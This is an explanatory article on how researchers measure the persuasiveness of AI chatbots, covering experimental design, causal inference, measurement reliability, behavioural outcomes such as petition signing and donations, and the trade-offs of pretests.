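# How AI persuasiveness is measured: experimental designs and their external validity

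## What does an AI persuasion experiment estimate?

Research on AI persuasion measures how much people's opinions change after they talk with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, or read a text that a chatbot wrote for that purpose. The chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to write replies. Much of this research responds to warnings from scholars, governments and AI companies that such systems could manipulate public opinion on a large scale.

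Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign survey respondents to different messages or conversations and then ask everyone the same questions. Field experiments, in which people encounter the message in an ordinary setting, are much rarer. In both cases, the headline result tends to be a single figure, for instance that an AI moved opinion by 13 points. To interpret that figure correctly, readers need to know its estimand, the exact quantity the study aims to estimate, including the comparison and the population it refers to.

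### One study from start to finish

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI systems with different kinds of human persuaders. Study 1 uses the same design as most work in this field, but with a more demanding human comparison than usual.

The participants were adults fluent in English, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They earned about £12 an hour. The researchers opened the study in four-hour windows each day because the human persuaders had to be online at the same time as the people they were persuading. Each conversation concerned one of ten stances on UK policy. Before the conversation, participants rated their attitude to the stance on three items, each from 0 to 100, and the average was the pretest. They answered the same items afterwards,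 and that average was the posttest.

A web application randomly assigned each participant, on arrival, to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control condition. People in the control condition chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Researchers call this an active control because participants do a similar task without the persuasion. In every conversation, the two sides took strict turns typing messages, for 2 to 10 turns. Participants could leave after the second turn, and the chat closed if either side was silent for four minutes. The median persuasive conversation had 6 turns and took 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine, and the software blocked copying and pasting so that human persuaders could not paste in text from a chatbot.

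The human persuaders came from three tiers: laypeople, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament that the team had run for the purpose, and, at the top, "elite debaters" who had competed at world championship level. The debaters had each held about five practice conversations beforehand, and cash bonuses of up to £1,000 were at stake. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models prompted to rely on information, a strategy that had been the most effective at changing attitudes in earlier experiments.

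AI was more persuasive than every class of human persuader. Averaged over Studies 1 and 2, it moved attitudes 13.9 percentage points (pp) further than the control chat did, on a 0 to 100 scale. In Study 1 it out-persuaded the laypeople and beat the elite debaters by 6.0 pp. Study 2 added coaching for the debaters and an AI slowed to human speed, and the coached debaters matched the slowed AI. No individual human persuader did better than the AI average. Study 3 replaced the debaters with 19 professional canvassers from a UK firm, who had held a median of roughly 10,000 conversations in their careers. They received the issues a week ahead and were paid £140 an hour. The canvassers moved attitudes 6.9 pp further than the control chat, and AI beat them by 5.9 pp (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). Human persuaders of all classes were also clearly persuasive. Among the conversations in Studies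 1 to 3 whose participants later answered a follow-up survey, the immediate effect was 7.3 pp for humans and 12.9 pp for AI.

These figures are regression estimates, not raw differences in averages. The model predicts each posttest score from the pretest score, the issue, the condition and the number of earlier conversations the participant had in the study. It also allows average scores to vary by persuader and participant. The coefficient on the condition estimates the persuasive effect, which is the average difference in the outcome between people assigned to persuasion and people assigned to the control condition.

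### Why random assignment permits a causal claim

A participant who scores 60 after talking with the AI might have scored 60 anyway. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gave the standard formal treatment of this problem, building on Donald Rubin's work. Every person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the score they would give after the persuasive conversation, and Y(0), the score they would give after the control chat. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). No one can observe this effect, because each person has only one of the conversations. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

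With a light switch one can simply try both positions. That works because the first flick leaves no trace on the second. A person who has just heard six turns of argument for a policy is no longer the person who had not heard them, so persuasion researchers cannot borrow the trick. They give up on the individual and estimate the average treatment effect instead:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

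Here E stands for the average over the population. The right-hand side contains two separate averages, and different people can supply them.

Four invented people make this concrete. The table lists both potential outcomes for each, which no real study could do.

| Person | Pretest | Y(0), after control chat | Y(1), after persuasion | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 44 | 60 | 16 |
| Ben | 50 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
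| Chloe | 60 | 62 | 80 | 18 |
| Dev | 50 | 54 | 56 | 2 |
| Average | 50 | 53 | 62 | 9 |

After persuasion, the average rises from 50 to 62, a gain of 12 points. The same people would have risen to 53 after a chat about gardening, perhaps because they had thought the question over or used the scale a little differently the second time. The average treatment effect is therefore 62 − 53 = 9 points, and a study without a control group would have overstated it by a third.

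Now suppose the researcher lets people choose their conversation, and Chloe and Dev, the two who would score highest even after the control chat, choose the political one. They average 68 afterwards, while Ana and Ben average 48 after the control chat. Of the 20-point difference, 10 points are the real effect of the political conversation on Chloe and Dev. The other 10 are the gap there would have been between the pairs if all four had had the control chat.

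Random assignment makes the conversation people get independent of who they are. Two of the four people can be assigned to each condition in six ways, which yield differences of −2, 1, 1, 17, 17 and 20 points. These average exactly 9, so the procedure is right on average, but a single assignment of four people can be far off and even have the wrong sign. With a thousand people in each condition, chance differences between the groups nearly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for about 1,000 completed conversations per human class, as many as the Prolific pool, their timetable and their budget allowed.

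Holland stressed that an average effect can hide differences between people. Two of the four people in the table moved a great deal and two hardly at all, so the average of 9 describes none of them. If an experiment reports only the average, readers cannot distinguish this population from one in which everybody moved by 9.

Randomization makes the groups comparable at the moment of assignment, but participants who drop out afterwards can make them differ. This problem is called differential attrition when dropout differs between conditions. In Study 1, 5.0% of matched participants never gave a final answer, and the rate was lower in the AI and control groups. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore computed Lee bounds, which trim the highest or lowest scores from the group with fewer dropouts until the groups are comparable. AI's estimated advantage over the human persuaders was above zero even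 at the lower bound.

### Compared with what?

In Holland's framework, the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. An AI's persuasiveness is therefore defined only relative to a specific alternative, and studies that look alike can use different alternatives.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 5,198 Prolific participants to a chatbot arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition in the United States, a video of a human advocate, or an unrelated control video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved support for immigrants' access to such benefits by 0.363 points and the human by 0.349, a difference well within chance. In Study 1, by contrast, AI beat skilled humans by a clear margin. The human in this experiment was a teacher speaking on camera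 for three minutes, in a recording the researchers picked because it had worked so well before, while the debaters in Study 1 typed their arguments live to a stranger. This difference may explain only part of the gap between the results, since the experiments also used different models, issues and countries. But because the human comparators differ, the two experiments have different estimands, even though both compare AI with humans.

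Some experiments randomize something other than exposure to persuasion. In the two experiments of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), every participant stated an attitude or belief, talked with an LLM instructed to shift it, and answered again, much as in Study 1. Only the warning was randomized, so the comparison between groups estimates the warning's effect. The unwarned participants' change from pretest to posttest corresponds to the 12 in the invented example. Because every participant talked with the persuading LLM, the experiments can't show how much of that change the LLM caused.

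### Internal and external validity

A study has internal validity when it correctly estimates the effect on its participants under the study's conditions. External validity is the extent to which the result holds for other people, settings, messages, outcomes and times. It has to be judged for a specific target, because the same experiment may be a good guide to persuasion in next month's paid online surveys but a poor guide to persuasion in a general election.

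Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, express the difference between a sample estimate and the effect in the population of interest as the sum of four biases. Random assignment removes two of them on average. Of the other two, one arises when people in the sample respond differently from people outside it, and the other when the treatment or outcome in the study differs from the one that matters. As an example of the first, if persuasion moved people who join survey panels by 13 points and everyone else by 5, and panel-joiners made up a tenth of the country, the national effect would be 5.8 points, but a flawless experiment on the panel would give 13. If both groups responded alike, the unrepresentative sample would not bias the estimate.

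Findley and colleagues coded more than 1,000 articles from 12 social science journals and found that about 65% touched on external validity, directly or indirectly, but very few gave it a dedicated discussion.

The most familiar question about Study 1 is whether its results generalize to other people. The participants had chosen to take part in paid research, and many came back for several sessions. AI's advantage over human persuaders held in participants' first sessions and in 45 of 49 subgroups, which is somewhat reassuring, but no subgroup included people who would never agree to fifteen minutes of typed policy debate.

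In the experiment, a stranger argued one side and nobody argued the other. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) lists the number of competing speakers among the basic features of a persuasion setting, and in politics there is usually more than one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much written persuasion happens between people who know each other, such as friends or doctors and their patients, and that an AI that persuades better than strangers may not persuade better than they do. The treatment was text generated live by particular models under a particular prompt, and the outcome was the average of three answers given immediately after the chat.

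Time is a dimension that is easy to overlook. The team collected its data between October 2025 and May 2026, using the models available then. Findley and colleagues point out that people who use a result will use it in the future, and nobody can check an inference about the future when the study is published. They add that the dimensions interact. A finding might hold in a different year, or with a different outcome measure, but not when both change.

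### From the average to the world

An effect of 13 pp on a 0 to 100 scale is an average shift of 13 points, which does not mean that 13 people in a hundred changed sides. In the invented table, only Ana crosses the midpoint because of the persuasion. Chloe moves furthest, but she was already in favour. The share of supporters rises by 25 pp, or 25 people per hundred, while the average attitude rises by 9 pp, or 9 points on the scale. With other starting positions, the same 9-point effect could have produced no new supporters.

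The estimate also doesn't measure how often such conversations take place. Chen and colleagues follow the political scientist John Zaller in separating two steps: a voter must receive a message before they can accept it. Survey experiments guarantee the first step by paying participants, and measure the second. If one adult in a hundred had a conversation that moved them by 13 pp on the scale, the national average would shift by 0.13 pp. A less persuasive message that reached everybody could easily have a larger effect. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a sustained exchange of 14 minutes is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

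The posttest also comes minutes after the last argument, so it cannot show how long the change lasts. When the team asked again months later, most of the effect had gone. According to Druckman, whether an attitude leads to behaviour depends on the attributes of the attitude, social norms, emotions and how much control people have over the behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and they ran a separate experiment with real charitable donations to measure behaviour directly.

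## How is persuasion measured, and do the measures agree?

In the experiments with debaters, AI moved attitudes by 13.9 pp, a figure based on the average of three answers. Other studies record a single answer on a five-point scale, a rating of the message, or a signature on a petition. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 comparisons of LLMs with human persuaders from seven studies. Nine used five-point scales, two used a 101-point scale, and one recorded whether people in a quiz complied with the persuader. Some questions concerned support for a policy, one concerned an intention to act, and two asked only how effective the message seemed. Overall, LLMs and humans were about equally persuasive, but results varied a lot between studies, and the researchers suggest that the different measures explain part of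 the variation.

### From one question to an average of three

The simplest measure is a single agree–disagree item. People read a statement such as "the minimum wage should rise" and choose one of five or seven answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A slider from 0 to 100 captures smaller changes in opinion. On a five-point scale, someone who comes to favor a policy slightly more may still choose "agree", and the study records no change.

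Some studies instead measure belief confidence, which is how sure people are that a factual statement is true, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Others measure vote intention, either as a choice of candidate or as the likelihood of voting for one. A person's answer on one measure can change without the others changing. For example, someone can lose confidence in a claim about immigrants and crime without changing their view of immigration policy, or come to like a candidate but still plan to vote for another.

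All such answers contain random error. The same person might put the slider at 55 before lunch and at 62 afterwards without having changed their mind. The textbook chapter *Measurement* calls instruments with less error more reliable. In the usual formal version, each answer is the person's true attitude T plus an error E, and reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from real differences between people:

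ρ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Averaging k items leaves T unchanged and divides the error variance by k, provided that the errors are independent. Putting Var(E)/k into the formula gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If one item has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of (3 × 0.5) / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75. Six items would reach 0.86, so each extra item adds less than the one before. The formula assumes that all the items measure the same attitude equally well. If all three items are statements in favour of the policy, people who tend to agree with everything will score too high on each, and averaging won't remove that error.

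To see how measurement error affects estimates of persuasion, suppose true attitudes have a standard deviation (SD) of 20 points, the error on a single item also has an SD of 20 points, and persuasion raises everyone's true attitude by 10 points.

| | One item | Average of three items | No random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| SD of the answers | 28.3 | 23.1 | 20.0 |
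| Raw effect | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Standardized effect | 0.35 SD | 0.43 SD | 0.50 SD |

Random measurement error doesn't change the raw effect on average, because the errors cancel out within each group, but it makes the estimate less precise. A study that compares posttest scores needs 1.5 times as many people with one item as with three to reach the same precision. The standardized effect is the raw effect divided by the SD of the answers. Error inflates that SD, which multiplies the standardized effect by √ρ, where ρ is the reliability of the measure. Two studies of identical persuasion could therefore report 0.35 and 0.43 SD because one used more items, which is one reason it is difficult to convert between scales.

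With yes-or-no outcomes, random error also shrinks the raw effect. If one person in ten accidentally ticks the wrong box, a true rise in support from 40% to 50% will appear as a rise from 42% to 50%, which is 8 percentage points instead of 10.

Some researchers think extra items are often unnecessary. Ang (2018) describes the marketing scholar John Rossiter's theory that one item is enough when both the attribute and its object are unambiguous. Support for a specific bill comes close to meeting that condition, while trust in "the government" does not. Even a clear question leaves some random error in the answers, so a single-item study needs more participants to compensate.

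### Asking people whether a message works

A cheaper method is to show people a message and ask them how convincing it is. Researchers call the result perceived message effectiveness, to distinguish it from the message's actual effect on opinions or behaviour. The method is common in public health, where even a small trial run of a campaign takes a lot of time and money, according to the National Communication Association. *Developing the Message Assessment Scale for Tobacco Prevention Campaigns* cites guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that a campaign can be expected to change attitudes after 12 to 18 months on air, and behaviour after 18 to 24. A rating takes seconds and requires no pretest or control group, and one participant can rate several messages. On the paper's six-item scale, people say how far they agree that an advertisement is powerful, meaningful,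 informative, convincing, worth remembering and attention-grabbing.

In 2018 the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe reviewed how often such ratings identify the more persuasive of two messages. He compared 151 pairs of messages from 35 studies, and the higher-rated message persuaded more in 58% of the pairs. This was not statistically significantly different from the 50% expected by chance. The average rank correlation between messages' ratings and their actual effects was practically zero (−0.05).

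Many health communication researchers had expected ratings of a message's effectiveness to predict its actual effects much better than they do. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) combined 40 estimates and found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes, after correcting for random error. Seth Noar and colleagues reviewed six studies that followed people after they saw tobacco education messages, and found that ratings had average correlations of 0.26 with intentions to quit and 0.20 with quitting behaviour.

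Both sets of results can be right, because these correlations compare people while O'Keefe's review compares messages. Suppose four people see advertisement A, rate it 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100, and then score 42, 46, 50 and 54 on support for a smoking ban. Four others see advertisement B, rate it 20, 40, 60 and 80, and score 44, 48, 52 and 56. Across the eight people, the correlation between rating and support is 0.90. But A has the higher average rating (60 against 50) and B the higher average support (50 against 48), so a campaign that relied on the ratings would choose the weaker advertisement.

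People's ratings of a message can correlate with their later behavior even when the message has no effect. A smoker who has already set a date for quitting is likely to find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing and is also likely to quit, so the rating reflects the smoker's existing plans more than the advertisement's effect.

Noar and other defenders of the method replied to O'Keefe that the studies in his review used very different rating questions, and that some design decisions may have artificially weakened the match between ratings and effects. Noise in the experiments could also weaken it. If message B truly persuades 2 points more than message A, but the experiment estimates the difference with a standard error of 3 points, A will appear more persuasive about a quarter of the time. Even perfect ratings would then look wrong in about a quarter of such pairs. How much this explains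 the 58% depends on how many of the 151 pairs differed only slightly in their true effects.

Defenders of these ratings have also studied which questions to ask. Baig (2021) found that people's ratings of an anti-smoking message tracked their attention to it, while their ratings of its effect on them tracked quitting behaviour. A three-statement scale from the University of North Carolina uses the second kind of rating. *Tailored Cigarette Warning Messages* gives one of the statements as "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke". Noar (2023) tested the university's scale for young people and found that advertisements from an anti-tobacco campaign scored higher than control videos. People who gave higher ratings also tended to have more negative attitudes to vaping and smoking and to be less susceptible to them, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.37. A single item did about as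 well as all three.

These improvements are useful, but most of the evidence for them still comes from correlations between people. It is also easier to distinguish a campaign advertisement from a control video than to choose between two finished advertisements.

People may also rate a message highly because it has already persuaded them. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed surveys of 202 and 204 people about messages that appeal to fear, and the data better fitted the opposite order, in which perceived effectiveness comes before persuasion. That order would make the ratings more meaningful, but it would not show that they rank messages correctly. *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* describes the debate about this as ongoing. Ratings are a weak basis for deciding which of two AI models is more persuasive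 if the models differ by only a few points.

### Replacing the participants with a model

Ratings by a language model cost even less than ratings by people. In one version, the model reads two messages and picks the one it predicts will persuade more. In another, one model simulates a persuadee with a given starting opinion, and a second model tries to persuade it. Researchers record the simulated persuadee's stated opinion before and after.

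A simulation predicts how people would respond, although its output looks like data from a survey experiment. Simulating ten thousand persuadees makes the prediction more stable but not more accurate. To check its accuracy, researchers have to compare it with human attitude change across many messages, as O'Keefe did with human ratings. A model that predicts which people will agree with a policy may still be unable to predict which message will change their attitudes. Models could also share biases. For instance, a judge model from the same developer as the persuader may favour a style that both learned in training.

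An automated measure can track human attitude change closely in favourable conditions. In experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to extract fact-checkable claims from conversations. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variance in persuasive effects, while the average number of accurate claims explained 75%.

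This is much stronger than anything in O'Keefe's review, and it compares conditions, which is the right level of analysis. But the conditions were few and very different. An unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, while one limited to human length and speed made about 12. A measure that easily separates these two might not separate two chatbots that each make 35 claims. The system also counted claims rather than judging persuasiveness, so its success doesn't show that a model's judgments of persuasiveness or a simulated persuadee's changes of opinion would track people's responses equally well.

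### Petitions, and whether attitudes predict them

Attitude scales, ratings and simulations are indirect measures when the concern is what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured attitudes and behaviour in the same two experiments, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the UK. Participants rated their support for a real petition and for the organization behind it on seven-point scales, then chatted for about seven minutes with an AI that either tried to get them to sign or discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. The petitions covered subjects from nuclear war to the treatment of pigs.

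Afterwards, participants rated their support again and could sign. To sign, they had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization. The researchers counted only people who completed every step, so stating an intention to sign did not count.

The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 pp in the first experiment and 19.7 pp in the second. In the first experiment, participants could also donate part of a bonus of between £0.50 and £4, and persuasion raised the average donation by £0.08, or 4.9 pp of the bonus. They could also click on the screen up to 100 times to raise more money, and persuaded participants clicked 2.3 times more than the control group. The effect on clicks was no longer significant without a petition about child poverty. In the second experiment, participants chose a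 charity to receive £0.25 that was not their own, and persuasion raised the share who chose the petition's sponsor by 6.1 pp.

Attitudes also changed. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 SD and support for the organization by 0.18 SD. The measures of attitudes and behaviour therefore agreed at least that a conversation with AI has some effect.

In two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the conversations that most increased support for a petition were not consistently the ones that most increased signing. The first experiment tested five AI models with three types of conversation each. Across these 15 conditions, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. The researchers concluded that studies of attitudes may generalize poorly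 to behaviour.

The correlations alone are weak support for that conclusion. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.05 across 15 data points is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.47 and 0.55. For a correlation of 0.18 across eight points, the range is −0.60 to 0.79. Random error in each condition's estimated effect also pulls the observed correlation towards zero. In the second experiment, the eight strategies' effects on signing ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 pp, which left little variation to predict.

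Comparing particular prompts gives clearer evidence that the two measures can disagree. In the first experiment, telling the AI to provide information about the issue raised petition support by 0.20 SD, against 0.07 SD for other prompts, but the effects on signing were about the same (12 and 13 pp). In the second experiment, the information prompt was again among the best for changing attitudes but had the smallest effect on signing of all eight, so a developer who chose a prompt by its effect on attitudes could easily have chosen the one that produced the fewest signatures. The largest effect on signing, 23.7 pp, came from a prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies, followed by one that told the AI to get people to plan when and how they would act.

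Self-reports have the same problem. Across conditions, people's ratings of how much they had learned correlated strongly with effects on petition support (0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second), but not with effects on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). An automated judge that rewards dense information could therefore predict attitudes very well and still fail to predict signatures.

Exploratory analyses suggest that the measures may disagree because they captured changes in different people. Attitudes moved mostly among those who did not already support the petition, whereas the increase in signing came mostly from those who did. Someone who already gives a petition 7 out of 7 cannot show more support on the scale, but may not have signed it. A conversation could mobilize this person to sign without changing their mind. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for a ceiling effect, in which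 people near the top of a scale have no room to move, and found that it did not account for the pattern.

### Donations from a £1 bonus

In Study 4 of the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser, or after the control chat. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, the same firm as in Study 3, which had raised money for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. The prompt differed from the one in the attitude experiments because the petition experiments had suggested that facts about impact work better for changing behaviour.

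Compared with the control chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points (pp) of the bonus (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0) and canvassers by 6.6 pp (1.5 to 11.6). The bonus was £1, so the average participant gave about 21p more after talking to the AI and about 7p more after talking to a canvasser. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 pp higher with AI than with canvassers, and donors also gave more on average with the AI.

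The paper's summary describes AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than it sounds, because the control group had only 341 people and the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 percentage points. The direct comparison between AI and canvassers is more certain because it does not depend on the control group. AI's effect was 14.7 percentage points larger, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

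AI also beat canvassers on attitudes in Study 3, so the two kinds of measure agreed in this comparison. This is compatible with the disagreement over petitions, since an AI could outperform canvassers on both measures even if a different prompt worked best on each.

People's impressions may also reveal little about why they were persuaded. In Study 4, participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had influenced them. The gap was largest for planning when and how to give, although the AI had been instructed to use a different strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

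Donations avoid some of the weaknesses of attitude scales, and because giving costs money, they offer a partial check on whether participants are just telling researchers what they want to hear. But £1 was only five minutes' earnings at the study's pay rate of about £12 an hour, and it came from a bonus rather than money participants already had. By comparison, AppcoUK's fundraising for the charity brought in £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Hackenburg and colleagues call the outcome "consequential but low-stakes" and say the results may differ for large or regular donations, or for votes.

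## Should opinions be measured before the message as well as after it?

Researchers can ask for an opinion both before and after the conversation, whereas they can record a donation only after it. In a posttest-only design, they randomly assign people to persuasion or control, ask for their opinion only at the end, and compare the two groups' averages. A pretest–posttest design with a control group adds the same question at the start. Some studies have a pretest but no control group. Everyone states an opinion, receives the message and answers again, and the average change is the estimated effect.

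Random assignment already makes the posttest-only comparison right on average. Researchers add a pretest mainly for precision, and to see which people moved. A pretest can't replace the control group. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 people read texts on ten issues, such as whether to expand the US Supreme Court or keep the penny. Some read neutral texts, and the others read arguments by GPT-4 or by one of three versions of a smaller model. Readers of GPT-4's arguments moved 0.055 scale points on average, and readers of the neutral texts moved 0.056. Without the control group, GPT-4 would have looked persuasive, because its readers' average movement was about 3.5 times the standard error.

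### Regression to the mean

People who give an unusually high or low answer tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, even if nothing has persuaded them. This is called regression to the mean. Suppose a hundred people's true support for a policy is 50 on a 0 to 100 scale, but half happen to answer 60 and half 40. An AI then talks to them and persuades no one, so when they answer again, both halves average 50. If the AI argued for the policy with everyone, the falls and rises would cancel out and the average change would be zero. If it argued against each person's first answer, pushing the 60s down and the 40s up, both halves would appear to have moved 10 points in its direction.

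More generally, if the two sets of answers have the same mean μ, the same SD and a correlation of r, people who first answer x will on average answer μ + r(x − μ) the second time. Their expected change is therefore (1 − r)(μ − x). If answers follow a bell curve and the AI always argues towards the mean, an AI that persuades nobody would still seem to move people by an average of about 0.8 × (1 − r) × SD. With r = 0.8 and an SD of 25 points, that is 4 points.

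In Study 2 of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), the chatbot always argued against the participant's pretest answer. The 6,157 participants gave their view of either a $15 federal minimum wage or in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. The pretest had no neutral option, so undecided participants had to pick a side, and their answers are the most likely to change when the question is asked again. The posttest scale had a midpoint, so they could easily move to a neutral answer.

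A placebo group that answered the same pretest but watched an unrelated video solves most of this problem. Chen and colleagues compared opponents who talked to the chatbot with opponents who watched the video, and did the same for supporters. Regression to the mean affects both sides of each comparison equally, so it cancels out. The effects on a yes-or-no version of the outcome ranged from 11.8 percentage points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

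Comparison with the placebo group doesn't show why the chatbots were more persuasive when arguing for the policies than against them (26.2 versus 11.8 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5). Participants' pretest answers determined which side the chatbot argued, so the two figures come from different people. As the researchers point out, opponents of the policies may have been easier to persuade than supporters.

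Chen and colleagues' analysis of persuasion strategies has no control group. A language model rated 4,790 chatbot conversations for ten strategies, and the researchers related each rating to the change from pretest to posttest. Each extra point on the rating for calls to action, such as suggestions to ring a state representative, was associated with a change 0.38 points larger on the five-point attitude scale. But someone who had ticked "disagree" without much conviction would probably have softened early in the chat. The chatbot could then have moved on to suggesting a phone call, and the posttest would have shown a large change even without that suggestion. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and warn that participants' receptiveness may have influenced which strategies the chatbot used.

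### How much precision a pretest adds

Let Y be the posttest and X the pretest, with the same variance σ² and a correlation of r within each group. Before comparing the groups, researchers can subtract any fixed multiple b of each person's pretest from their posttest. This introduces no bias, because random assignment gives both groups the same expected pretest average. It does change the variance:

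Var(Y − bX) = σ²(1 + b² − 2br)

Setting b = 0 ignores the pretest and leaves the variance at σ². Setting b = 1 gives the change score, with variance 2σ²(1 − r). The variance is smallest at b = r, where it equals σ²(1 − r²). Researchers get close to this minimum by including the pretest as a covariate in a regression, which estimates b from the data. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their experiments with debaters.

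| Correlation r | Variance with pretest as covariate | Variance with change scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The figures are multiples of the posttest-only variance. At r = 0.8, 1,000 people give about the same precision as 2,800 without a pretest if the analysis uses covariate adjustment, or 2,500 if it uses change scores. In large samples, covariate adjustment is never less precise than change scores, because its multiplier is smaller by (1 − r)², which cannot be negative. Below r = 0.5, change scores are less precise than ignoring the pretest.

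Change scores overcorrect for chance differences between the groups at the pretest. If the persuasion group happens to start 5 points ahead of the control group and the pretest-posttest correlation (r) is 0.8, only 4 of those points should remain at the posttest because of regression to the mean. Change scores subtract all 5 points instead of the 4 that covariate adjustment subtracts.

Some studies combine the two methods by using the change score as the outcome and the pretest as a covariate. This gives exactly the same estimate of the treatment effect as using the posttest as the outcome with the same covariate, but the pretest's coefficient is smaller by 1. A coefficient near zero in this model therefore means that the coefficient would be near 1 with the posttest as the outcome, which is what one would expect if the pretest predicted the posttest very well. Dalmiere and colleagues analysed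 their data this way and questioned whether the pretest was a useful covariate because its coefficient was not significant, but that result doesn't show that the pretest was a poor covariate.

### Does the first answer affect the second?

A pretest might also change the effect it helps to estimate. People who have just given an answer may stick to it, which would make persuasion look weaker. The question may also start them thinking about the issue before they see the message, or reveal the purpose of the study.

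The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design in 1949 that can detect such influence. It has four groups: persuasion and control with a pretest, and persuasion and control without one. Here are some invented posttest averages:

| | Persuasion | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pretest | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| Without pretest | 62 | 52 | 10 |

The control groups had the same average, so answering the pretest did not shift opinions by itself. But it reduced the message's effect from 10 points to 8.

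In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) likewise randomly assigned the design as well as the message in six survey experiments, two with students and four with online panel members. One experiment told some people that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the US federal budget. Another described spending on the poor either as "welfare" or as "assistance to the poor". Across the six, designs that measured opinions more than once gave more precise estimates than posttest-only designs, and the effects did not differ significantly. In an experiment with 965 students, many of those whose answers had changed said that their opinions had stayed the same, so they can't have been trying very hard to stay consistent with their first answers. Clifford and colleagues recommended repeated measurement whenever possible.

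Many researchers followed this advice. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a count of 83 peer-reviewed studies that used it to justify repeated measurement in the first four years after it was published.

A much larger replication found that pretests do reduce effects. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, recruited 13,163 US adults from three survey panels and ran three experiments in each panel, both with and without a pretest. The effect was smaller with a pretest in all nine comparisons, by 10% to 56% (median 25%). Only three of the differences were individually significant, but if pretests made no difference, all nine effects would be smaller by chance only about once in 500 times. On Prolific, where many AI persuasion studies recruit, the information about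 foreign aid raised support by 11.1 points on a 0 to 100 scale without a pretest and by 6.8 points with one.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. To detect a pretest's influence, researchers must compare a message's effect with and without the pretest. The difference is smaller than either effect and harder to estimate precisely. Jordan and colleagues had nearly ten times as many observations as Clifford and colleagues, who could easily have missed a one-quarter reduction in the effect.

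Jordan and colleagues still recommend pretests for most studies, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. That depends on the size of the study. Suppose the true effect is 10 points, the standard deviation is 25, pretest and posttest opinions correlate at 0.8, and a pretest shrinks the effect by a fifth. With 200 people per group, the posttest-only estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points. Adding a pretest reduces the standard error to 1.5 points but makes the estimate 2 points too low on average, so its typical error is also 2.5 points. With 1,000 people per group, the typical error is 1.1 points without a pretest and 2.1 with one.

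In large AI experiments, a pretest could make the estimated effect less accurate, though it would still help in ranking two models. If the pretest shrinks both models' effects by a fifth, the gap between them also shrinks by a fifth, but the standard error of that gap falls by two-fifths. A large study could get both a more accurate effect estimate and a more precise comparison between models by giving most participants a pretest and omitting it for a random subset in each condition.

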